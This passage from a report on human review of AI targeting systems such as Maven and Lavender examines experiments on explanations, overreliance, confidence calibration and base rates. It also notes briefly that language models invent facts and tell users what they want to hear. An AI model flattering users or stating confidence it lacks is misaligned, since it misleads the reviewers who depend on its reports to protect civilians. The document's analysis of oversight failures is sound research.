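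Two of the apartments had one bedroom but an unusual number of bathrooms. One had two, and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The formula overpriced both because it adds value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected the three-bathroom price less than people who couldn't. Their estimates for the two-bathroom apartment were also further from its real sale price, and people with no model came closer than either group. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new workers and lower prices, closer to the American average, and got almost the same results.

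In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's answers but worse at correcting its mistakes. Mayne and colleagues judged explanations written by language models by whether they made the model's answers easier to predict. A requirement that reviewers "understand" targeting software could likewise make them better at predicting its recommendations and worse at correcting the wrong ones.

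The researchers suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because they were busy with the numbers. They tested this by showing some people a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The warning didn't explain how the model worked. It was easy to write because the researchers had chosen the apartment for its oddness, whereas a targeting system would have to detect odd cases by itself. An equivalent for the white van might be a note that the model's training data included few vehicles like it in towns.

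### Doctors and misleading advice

Doctors have more expertise than online workers and more reason to care about the answer, but explanations have not helped them much either. The review of medical imaging describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time unaided, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heat map. Almost all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

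*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, is the medical experiment closest to the problem of a wrong target recommendation, because it tested what happens when the model is deliberately misleading. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to see an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The clinicians, who worked in 13 American states, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had made systematically biased.

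Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided baseline when they used the standard model with its explanations. It fell 11.3 points below that baseline when they saw the biased model's predictions, and the explanations did not make up for the harm. The clinicians had the patients' symptoms and examination results, so they could have noticed that a prediction made no sense. Many evidently trusted the prediction over their own judgement, or didn't look closely enough at the explanation to see what was wrong with the model.

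Sarah Jabbour, the lead author, told Michigan Medicine that there was "still a lot to be done to develop better explanation tools". Better tools may well help, but Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that clearer or more convincing explanations won't be enough.

### Hacking alerts from drones

The recent experiment closest to military work concerns attacks on the computer networks that control drones. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to audit 20 alerts after the event. The participants had experience with AI but were not military drone operators. The researchers chose the alerts so that the detection software was right about 14 and wrong about six, and they scrambled its confidence scores so that the scores did not indicate whether it was right. A third of the participants saw no explanation,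 a third had a dashboard with several kinds of explanation, including Shapley values and counterfactuals, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same material.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Estimated catch rate | 30% | 30% | 20% |
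| Estimated false rejection rate | 24% | 7% | 7% |

The first three rows are the published averages. The last two are estimates calculated from them, assuming participants could only accept or reject each verdict. With the dashboard, for instance, people agreed with an average of 17.2 of the 20 verdicts and judged 14.8 correctly, so they must have accepted about 13 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones.

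People without explanations were right 62 percent of the time, less than the 70 percent they would have scored by accepting every verdict. The dashboard raised accuracy to 74 percent, but on these estimates only by stopping people from rejecting correct verdicts. Dashboard users caught no more wrong verdicts than people without explanations, and chatbot users caught fewer. Unlike the imaginary reviewers, dashboard users did get better overall at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. That is a real benefit, but it wouldn't help a civilian whom the software had wrongly flagged.

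Nguyen and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the third row of the table, which covers only cases where a participant at first correctly disagreed with the software. In those cases, people who saw explanations were much more likely to give up their correct judgement. This is hard to reconcile with a steady catch rate, though the way the researchers averaged results across participants may explain part of the difference. Each group also had only about 19 people. By either measure, explanations did not help people catch more of the software's mistakes.

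The chatbot is relevant to targeting because Maven already contains language models. Participants rated it slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness and related qualities (4.10 against 3.90), although both gave access to the same evidence. Nguyen and colleagues think the chatbot's fluent answers may have made it easier to accept the software's verdicts without checking the data.

### What the meta-analyses add

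*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. It compared people working with AI against whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work using AI agents that find new studies, extract their results and recalculate the average with little human involvement. It estimates the gap at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the larger figure doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. The agents may misread some papers, although they follow a protocol registered in advance.

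Both figures compare people using AI advice with the better of the person or the AI alone, so they don't measure the effect of explanations. An army that must keep a person in the decision might care more about whether the software improves on unaided people. Still, the meta-analyses count against the assumption that a human check makes software safer. The 2024 analysis did find that adding the AI improved on people alone when the people were better at the task, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful for judgements she could make well without the software, such as whether an object in a sharp picture is a drainpipe. She is likely to be least useful where the software detects patterns that she can't.

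### Mazes and the cost of checking

The strongest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from experiments with mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The researchers had it suggest the wrong exit in one maze out of five. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

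Showing people the AI's route made no difference on mazes of 10 by 10 squares, because they were so easy, and no noticeable difference on mazes of 25 by 25. On mazes of 50 by 50, which take a long time to solve, people who saw the route accepted the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw only its suggestion, and were more accurate overall. Checking the route for walls is much less work than solving the maze.

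Written directions such as "left, left, up, right" did not help, even though they gave the same route. Readers had to trace the steps on the maze themselves, which took nearly as much effort as solving it. The researchers also tested a version that was much easier to check, in which the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. That is a small sample, but the result is hardly surprising, because the blue line marked the AI's error.

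Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, which contradicts the idea that overreliance is a fixed flaw in human thinking. When the researchers paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent, people accepted fewer wrong answers. By the same reasoning, an analyst who gets credit for the number of targets she approves and none for the errors she catches would have less reason to check. An explanation can make checking easier, but her superiors determine whether she benefits from doing it.

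Explanations are also unusually easy to check in the mazes. The whole problem is on the screen, the rules are clear, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a path through a wall. A heat map of the van has no comparable mistake to spot. If the model mistakes a drainpipe for a missile, the map may highlight the drainpipe just as neatly as it would a missile.

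### Making people decide first

Designers can also try to make people think harder before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation, or making them wait for it. These significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations.

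People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, and people tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people also relied less on the AI when it was right. In the terms of the worked example, at least part of the effect was a lower criterion, meaning that people became readier to reject recommendations whether right or wrong, whereas explanations had made them readier to accept them.

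That would be a serious drawback in most jobs, but it may suit targeting better. If the reviewers in the example went back to the basic screen, they would stop 12 wrong strikes instead of 8, but they would also reject 16 real targets instead of 8. A commander may find that trade unacceptable in a desperate battle and worthwhile in a crowded city. Whenever a designer decides what appears on the screen first, she is also choosing how much risk to impose on civilians.

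The third apartment experiment supports the same idea. When 1,000 people estimated all the prices before seeing the model, those who could see its formula were no worse at correcting its errors than those who couldn't. People who have already estimated an apartment's price have probably noticed its extra bathrooms. Similarly, a reviewer who had to describe the van before seeing its label might write down "pipes on roof", and "missile carrier" would then conflict with something she had already seen. Writing a description first takes time on every recommendation, including the right ones.

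### When an explanation lets people check

Fok and Weld (2023) give the best account of these results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the recommendation, and that checking must be easier than working out the answer alone.

They borrow a comparison from computer science. Some problems take an enormous amount of work to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Working out whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring regions match can take a very long time, but you can check a finished map by looking along its borders. The highlighted route through the maze is also easy to check, and so is the answer that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm when it comes with a passage from a trusted encyclopedia that says so.

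Highlighting words in a film review, by contrast, doesn't let the reader check the AI's answer. An AI might call a review positive and accurately highlight "the special effects wowed me", even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. To find that out, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task she started with. Fok and Weld call this being plausible but wrong. An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. Someone who notices the bad reason may then reject the right answer, or have to work the problem out from scratch, in which case the explanation has saved her no time.

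Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, which include the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, they did better than either alone, but they did equally well with a confidence score and no explanation. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results had come out, so knowing that an explanation had worked could have made it look checkable. But the maze experiments tested a version of the idea by registering predictions in advance about when explanations would reduce overreliance. Most of those predictions held, although the one about medium-sized mazes failed.

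Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A justification that someone invents after solving a problem by intuition is unfaithful, but it is still useful if other people can check it. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. Their argument fits the sharp drone video better than the blurred one, where learning that the model had responded to the dirt track would be a good reason to disregard the flag. Fok and Weld agree that a doctor should worry if an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but they think such glaring faults are too rare to make much difference to people's decisions overall.

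### What a reviewer of targets can check

Some explanations that a targeting system might offer are quick to check. If the software calls a building a barracks and links to the dated report behind that claim, a reviewer can see in seconds that the report is ten years old. A highlighted object in a sharp picture is also quick to check, provided that the reviewer knows what missile launchers and drainpipes look like. Without that knowledge, she can't use the highlight to verify the software's answer.

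Fok and Weld give another version of the maze that is closer to the van example. The AI is asked which of three exits has the shortest route, and it highlights the route to one of them. That route may be valid, but it doesn't show whether the other two are shorter. Fok and Weld predict that the explanation would help only if it showed all three routes. By the same logic, a panel showing why the van resembles a missile carrier doesn't show whether it resembles a plumber's van just as much.

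Explanations based on phone records are among the hardest to check. Many of the failed experiments asked people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or a borrower would repay a loan, and showed them which features had counted most. Those features could not settle the question, because the answer depended on things that neither the person nor the model could see. A list showing that a man changed his phone and belonged to a certain messaging group is the same kind of explanation. If explanations help by letting people check a recommendation, there is no reason to expect this list to help a reviewer who cannot separately check whether the man belongs to the armed group. The experiments suggest that it may make her more inclined to approve him as a target.

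In one respect, the reviewer's task is easier than the maze task in the laboratory. Someone who sees that a suggested route goes through a wall still has to find the right exit, but the law doesn't ask the reviewer to prove that the van is harmless. If she tries to verify the recommendation and can't, she has a reason to reject it. A system that let her quickly see that a claim was unsupported would therefore help her catch errors even if it didn't reveal the truth about the van, but only if her commander accepted "I couldn't verify it" as a reason.

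Even a conscientious reviewer will accept some wrong recommendations. Fok and Weld object to calling every such error overreliance. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI 99.999 percent, and she is unsure, she should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They would judge her by whether she relied on the better source given what she knew at the time. This standard is fair to an individual reviewer, and a tribunal would probably judge her conduct in much the same way. But it is a poor test of an explanation panel, because a reviewer who sensibly defers to the software every time will never reject a wrong target. An army that wants to know whether the panel protects civilians has to measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations.

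## What a confidence figure means

"Confidence" can refer to several different things, so a score of 0.87 beside a white van does not necessarily mean an 87 percent chance that the van carries missiles.

| What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from | What it means for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of 0.87 | The model's own arithmetic | Among the labels the model knows, "missile carrier" fits best by a wide margin |
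| Calibrated probability of 87 percent | A raw score that engineers have corrected against cases with known answers | Of many vehicles given this figure, about 87 in 100 were missile carriers |
| Accuracy of 87 percent | A past test | The system was right in 87 percent of test cases, which may have looked nothing like this one |
| "High confidence" | An analyst's judgement | The analyst thinks the sources are good |

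In American intelligence standards, "likely" describes the odds that a judgement is true, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind it. An analyst can therefore have low confidence in a judgement that something is very likely, and a reviewer has no basis for converting "high confidence" into a probability such as 90 percent.

It can also be unclear which claim a figure applies to. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports an "85% confidence prediction that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank", adds that the tank poses a threat, and recommends striking it with artillery. The 85 percent may apply only to the claim that the vehicle is a tank. If 90 percent of the tanks in the area are the enemy's, and 90 percent of those pose a threat, the chance that the vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat is 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 69 percent.

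### From raw score to probability

In a common design, an image model gives each possible label a number, and a formula turns the numbers into shares that add up to one. Suppose the van gets 3 for "missile carrier", 1 for "delivery van" and −1 for "bus". The formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 0.4, and divides each result by the total. The shares are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the screen shows the largest as 0.87.

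The shares add up to one whatever the camera is pointing at. If the drone films a combine harvester and the model has no label for harvesters, the formula still divides the total among carriers, vans and buses, and one of them may get a high score.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Among all the cases that get a score of *p*, a proportion *p* must be correct:

P(correct | score = *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p*

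Large neural networks often fail this test. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that they tended to be overconfident, and that a simple correction removed much of the error. Engineers divide the model's numbers by a constant, chosen so that its scores match its accuracy on labelled pictures it has not trained on. If that constant were 2, the van's numbers would become 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and its score would fall from 0.87 to 0.67. The picture and the ranking of the labels would not change.

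The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. Engineers sort test cases into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of cases that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, accₘ is the share of cases in the bin that were right, and confₘ is their average confidence score. The following example uses an invented test of 1,000 recommendations.

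| Average score in the bin | Recommendations | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 104 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **699** | | | **0.111** |

The scores are off by about 11 percentage points on average. The error is largest for the highest scores, where a reviewer is least likely to hesitate, and a recommendation scored at 0.95 is wrong one time in five.

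A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. If 2 percent of the vehicles in a district are missile carriers, a program that gives every vehicle a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one vehicle from another. Scores can also be calibrated on average but badly wrong for one group. Suppose a system gives 1,000 vehicles a score of 0.9 and identifies 900 of them correctly, so its calibration error is zero. Those 900 could include 780 of the 800 vehicles on open roads but only 120 of the 200 in towns. A score of 0.9 would then mean a 60 percent chance of being right in a town, where a wrong strike is likely to kill the most civilians.

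### Ninety percent of what?

An accuracy rate from testing is harder to interpret than a calibrated probability, because its meaning depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everyone the system examines. Suppose a system examines 100,000 people, flags 90 percent of the real targets among them and correctly clears 95 percent of everyone else. If 1,000 of those people are real targets, the system flags 900 of them along with 4,950 other people, so only about 15 percent of the people it flags are real targets. If 10,000 are real targets, the figure is about 67 percent.

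| | 2 percent are real targets | 10 percent are real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Other people | 98,000 | 90,000 |
| Real targets flagged | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Other people flagged | 4,900 | 4,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 67% |

The software is the same in both columns. In the first, nearly three out of four flags are wrong, because 5 percent of a very large group is more people than 90 percent of a small one. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real targets flagged and *f* the share of other people flagged, then

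share of flags that are right = (*s* × *b*) / [*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

A contractor could truthfully call this system 90 percent accurate, because it finds 90 percent of the targets. At the 2 percent base rate, the contractor could also call it 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 94,900 of the 100,000 people correctly. By that second measure, a program that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate. The reviewer needs to know what share of the flags are right, and neither figure measures that. For 90 percent of the flags to be right at that base rate, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 490 people who are not targets, compared with one in 20 now.

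Even after human review, most of the people approved for attack could be the wrong ones. Reviewers who reject 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 20 percent of right ones, like those using the basic screen in the earlier example, would approve 1,440 real targets and 1,960 other people, so 58 percent of those approved would be the wrong people.

The base rate, the share of candidates that are real targets, depends on where an army uses the software. It is high among vehicles in a military convoy near the front and low among the residents of a city. Missile carriers are rare, so it is convenient for a tester to fill half the test set with them, but the test then measures performance under conditions that no reviewer will meet.

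### The 90 percent claimed for Lavender

The best-known accuracy figure for a system that flags people is the 90 percent claimed for Lavender. Officers told +972 Magazine that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. They said the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists on that basis about two weeks into the war. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same officers, attributes the check to Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender.

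On this account, the figure is the share of flags that were right. It therefore already allows for the base rate, the arithmetic that turned 90 percent into 27 does not apply to it, and critics who cite Lavender as an example of that error are mistaken. That accuracy is still demanding. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people in a population of about 2.3 million. To find 90 percent of 30,000 members with 90 percent of its flags right, a system could wrongly flag only about one in 750 other residents. Most of those residents are women and children, whom a program can clear without much difficulty, so the task is easier than that ratio suggests.

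Sampling error is a minor concern, since a random sample of 300 people would give a margin of about three percentage points either way. The checkers' definition of a correct identification is a more serious problem. They reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. One source told +972 that the data used to train Lavender included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants, and that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the checkers used the same loose definition, a civil defence worker could have counted as a correct identification.

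The size of the list also raises doubts about the 90 percent figure. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak were militants, Lavender had found about 33,300 of them, more than the highest estimate of the membership of Hamas's military wing. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whom the list also covered, could account for some of the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. But Lavender would still have had to find nearly every member of both groups, including junior ones whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked. A broader definition of "militant" is a simpler explanation.

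The 90 percent figure also applied only to the list as it was when the staff checked it. +972 reports that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and that the army set a threshold above which a person became a target. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold flags more real targets but also more people who are not targets. If the system in the example were adjusted to flag 95 percent of real targets and clear only 90 percent of other people, it would flag 1,900 people correctly and 9,800 wrongly. The share of correct flags would fall from 27 to 16 percent.

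Even a correct flag could lead to the wrong man, because Lavender tracked people through their phones. The same officer said that a target might have given his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger. In the passage Common Dreams quotes, he said these cases were "most of the mistakes". A check of whether the named person belonged to Hamas would not necessarily have counted them, so the 10 percent may not include them.

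Officers had at first made further checks for such errors, but once they saw that the system was usually right, they checked only that the target was male. One source said the reasoning was that even when you don't know whether the machine is right, "statistically it's fine". This treats the average for a whole list as if it were evidence about each man on it. Dropping the checks also removed the only way of finding out whether the 90 percent figure still held. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

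One officer who defended Lavender said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger distort judgement, and a system that was wrong 10 percent of the time could be better than the people it replaced. Checking this would require the error rate of analysts working without Lavender, which does not appear to be public.

In an online account of its data tools, last updated on 19 October 2026, the Israeli military (IDF, 2024) repeats its claim that Lavender is only a database. It also says its tools make analysts' work more precise and less prone to error, but gives no accuracy figure. The database claim is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the commander of Unit 8200's data science centre, which +972 obtained on video. He described a system that ranks people by their likeness to known militants, and said staff set the threshold.

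### Maven's published figures

The most widely quoted figures for Maven come from early tests on tanks. According to Just Security, the system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Just Security doesn't date the tests, but the figures had appeared in the press by early 2024, and the models have changed since. The figures are evidence that the early system was worse than people at this task, but we can learn little from them about the version used in Iran.

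If the 60 percent is the share of tanks that Maven recognised, it also doesn't show what share of other vehicles, such as tractors, Maven labelled as tanks. A reviewer needs both rates. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and 1,000 other large vehicles. If Maven recognised 60 of the tanks and mislabelled 1 percent of the other vehicles as tanks, 86 percent of its tank flags would be right. If it mislabelled 5 percent, only 55 percent would be. Just Security also doesn't report how well the analysts did in snow, so the comparison with them there is incomplete.

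Manson's book gives a different kind of figure for the first Maven algorithms, used in Somalia from late 2017. Kraus reports that more than half of their detections were incorrect. During a live raid in the same period, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. A tool with many false alarms can still help people decide where to look, but it is much less useful for deciding what to strike.

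No official accuracy figure for the current system appears to be public. The Pentagon has been readier to talk about speed. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, says that computer vision raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding language models raised it to 5,000. At that rate, a 5 percent error rate would mean 250 wrong targets a day. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point, the US Army's academy, notes that algorithms can exceed people at recognising objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

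An accurate detection can also lead to a disputed strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's vehicle label was correct, but its confidence score for that label, however well calibrated, could not have shown who was inside.

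Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the US introduced it. It is unclear whether the software caused the rise, because the US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017 and has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. But Somalia was one of the first places where the US tried the technology, and the evidence from there does not support the claim that it makes strikes more precise.

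Senator Slotkin's bill would address accuracy more directly than the others. According to Just Security, it would require the Pentagon to show that AI systems used for force have error rates no higher than those of trained human operators. Early Maven would have failed that test on the published figures. But "error rate" could refer to tanks the system misses or to tractors it labels as tanks, and a system can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other. For example, a model that flagged almost nothing would rarely flag a civilian but would miss most of the enemy.

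### Why battlefield conditions break calibration

Engineers calibrate a confidence score on a particular set of cases so that it matches how often the system is correct, and the match holds only while new cases resemble those. The ICRC warns that developers will struggle to make test data representative of what a system meets in use. This is harder in war than in most settings.

The probability that a score represents depends on the base rate, which can change. If engineers calibrated the van's score on pictures of which half showed missile carriers, a score of 0.87 means odds of about 6.7 to 1 that the vehicle is a carrier. In a town where 1 in 100 such vehicles is a carrier, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the same picture gives odds of 6.7 to 99, or a probability of about 6 percent. The probability falls because harmless vans are much more common in the town than in the calibration pictures,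 even though the model reads the picture as accurately as before.

The share of a system's flags that are right can also fall as the army destroys its targets. If a system flags 90 of the 100 launchers in a district and 45 harmless vehicles, two-thirds of its flags are right. After the army destroys 80 launchers, the system will flag about 18 of the remaining 20. If as many harmless vehicles pass through as before, it will still flag 45 of them, and only 29 percent of its flags will be right.

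Weather and terrain change the pictures, as snow did for Maven, and the scores may not fall along with the accuracy, which could mislead a reviewer. Ovadia and colleagues, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), tested a range of methods on data increasingly unlike the training data and found that calibration generally got worse, even when the scores had been corrected on familiar data. Damage can also reduce accuracy. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, Maven's algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

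An enemy will also change its behaviour on purpose. The ICRC says opposing forces may act in deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete. If launcher crews learn that drones look for cylinders on roofs, they will cover their missiles or move them inside. Real launchers then get low scores, and more of the high scores belong to people carrying pipes. The same happens with phone records when militants give up the habits the model was trained to detect, while displaced families go on changing phones.

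Old data can make a score wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. A phone number that belonged to a fighter last month may belong to his cousin now, and the model will score the cousin using the fighter's calls.

A subtler error comes from combining scores as if their sources were independent. Suppose there is an even chance that a house is a command post, and three sources, each taken alone, would raise that to 80 percent. Each source multiplies the odds by 4. If the three are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98 percent. If all three rest on the same intercepted phone call, the correct figure is still 80 percent. Software that assumes independence will show 98 percent anyway, and the reviewer will see three sources in agreement. In most real cases the sources partly overlap, and the correct figure is somewhere between the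 two.

Manson writes that Cukor pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in real wars because he thought that was the only way to improve them and teach people to trust them. He was right that no test range reproduces a war, but combat data improves a model's calibration only if somebody establishes which targets were real and feeds the answers back. Until then, reviewers are relying on scores that nobody has checked.

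### Estimating uncertainty

Some methods give a reviewer separate scores for two sources of doubt. A picture may be too blurred for any model to classify, in which case the reviewer needs a better picture. Or it may be sharp but unlike anything in the training data, in which case another sharp picture won't help and the reviewer should distrust the model.

An ensemble addresses the second problem. Engineers train several models on the same task from different random starting points and compare their scores. If five models give the van 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.55 and 0.31, the average is 0.72, and the wide spread shows the reviewer that the training data did not settle this case. Ensembles were among the best methods in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. But they need several times the computing power of a single model, and models that all learned from desert pictures, or from the same loose definition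 of a militant, can all make the same mistake.

A prediction set replaces the single label with a list of the labels that remain plausible. In the simplest version, known as conformal prediction, engineers run the model on 999 labelled pictures it has not trained on and record the score it gives the correct label in each. They then set a cutoff that 900 of those scores meet. If the cutoff is 0.10, the screen shows every label that scores at least 0.10. For the white van, those are "missile carrier" (0.867) and "delivery van" (0.117), so the reviewer can see that the system has not ruled out a delivery van.

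The method guarantees that the list will include the right label at least 90 percent of the time, on average, if new pictures come from the same conditions as the 999. A change of season can break that condition. The guarantee is an average over all vehicles, so it may not hold for the ones an army is about to attack. Among 1,000 vehicles, the list may omit the right label for about 100. If 50 of those vehicles get a list containing only "missile carrier", all 50 labels could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

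A system can also abstain, making no recommendation when its score is too low. If the system in the calibration table withheld everything below its top bin, it would make 500 recommendations instead of 1,000, and 80 percent would be right instead of 70. Abstention can work even when the scores are not true probabilities, as long as they rank cases in roughly the right order. But a commander who wants more targets can lower the cutoff, as the Lavender officer said they did under pressure from his superiors.

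### Confidence stated by a language model

There are several ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. Its developers can read the probability it assigned to each word of an answer, or a user can ask how sure it is. The probabilities are often fairly informative. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on exam questions were well calibrated after its initial training, and that later training to make it a helpful assistant worsened their calibration.

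Stated confidence is less reliable. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that models asked for a percentage tended to be overconfident and mostly gave multiples of five between 80 and 100. Those models are now old, but overconfidence has not disappeared. In the 2026 study of texts by teenagers, the least accurate of the six models was also the most confident. A percentage in a chatbot's answer is generated text, and nothing in how the model produces it guarantees that it reflects a count of past successes.

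The US military knows that language models tend to invent facts and to tell users what they want to hear, and does not yet have sufficient fixes for either problem, according to GZERO Media's summary of Manson's account. An officer who asks a model "are you sure it's a launcher?" may therefore get a higher or lower confidence figure depending on the wording of the question.

A better approach is to ask the model the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, grouped a model's answers by meaning and found that a wide spread of meanings helped to identify answers it had made up. The method catches guesses, because they vary, but not an error that the model repeats every time. If the only file on a building lists it as a barracks, the model will probably answer "barracks" 20 times out of 20, even if the file is ten years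 old.

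## Whether showing confidence improves decisions

A good confidence score ought to help reviewers decide which recommendations need a closer look. Researchers have tested this idea since the 1990s in simulated firefights, flight simulators and drone missions, and more recently with chatbots. People usually accept more advice when the score is high and less when it is low, but the score often has not made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

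### Friend or unknown

The experiments closest to targeting imitate a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit mounted on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If the device receives a reply, it displays "friend". Otherwise it displays "unknown", because the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a comrade with a broken transponder.

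Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave people an imperfect aid for identifying targets in a simulated battle and told only some of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their response criterion to its reliability more appropriately. Knowing the aid's overall reliability is useful, but it only affects how cautious a soldier is on average. It can't help him tell apart two targets that the aid labels "unknown".

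Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, displayed the reliability of an identification aid on screen, where it could change during the task. They showed it as either a pie chart or a "random mesh", a speckled patch whose mix of colours represents reliability, and placed each either inside the symbol for the target's identity or apart from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both identity and reliability, and they told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which used still scenes, the advantage in telling targets apart appeared only when reliability was fairly low.

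Knowing how a detector errs can also make people more likely to repeat its errors. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson gave soldiers a detector that was more likely to pick out one type of target than another. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands says that people who had learned of a detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. He adds that people detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

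Following the bias can be sensible. Suppose a detector highlights nine of every ten enemies and five of every ten friends, and there are equal numbers of each. A highlighted figure is an enemy 64 percent of the time, so a soldier who knows this is right to lean towards "enemy". But if he judges every highlighted figure to be an enemy, more than a third of them will be friends.

### Pilots and ice

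The best result for confidence displays comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

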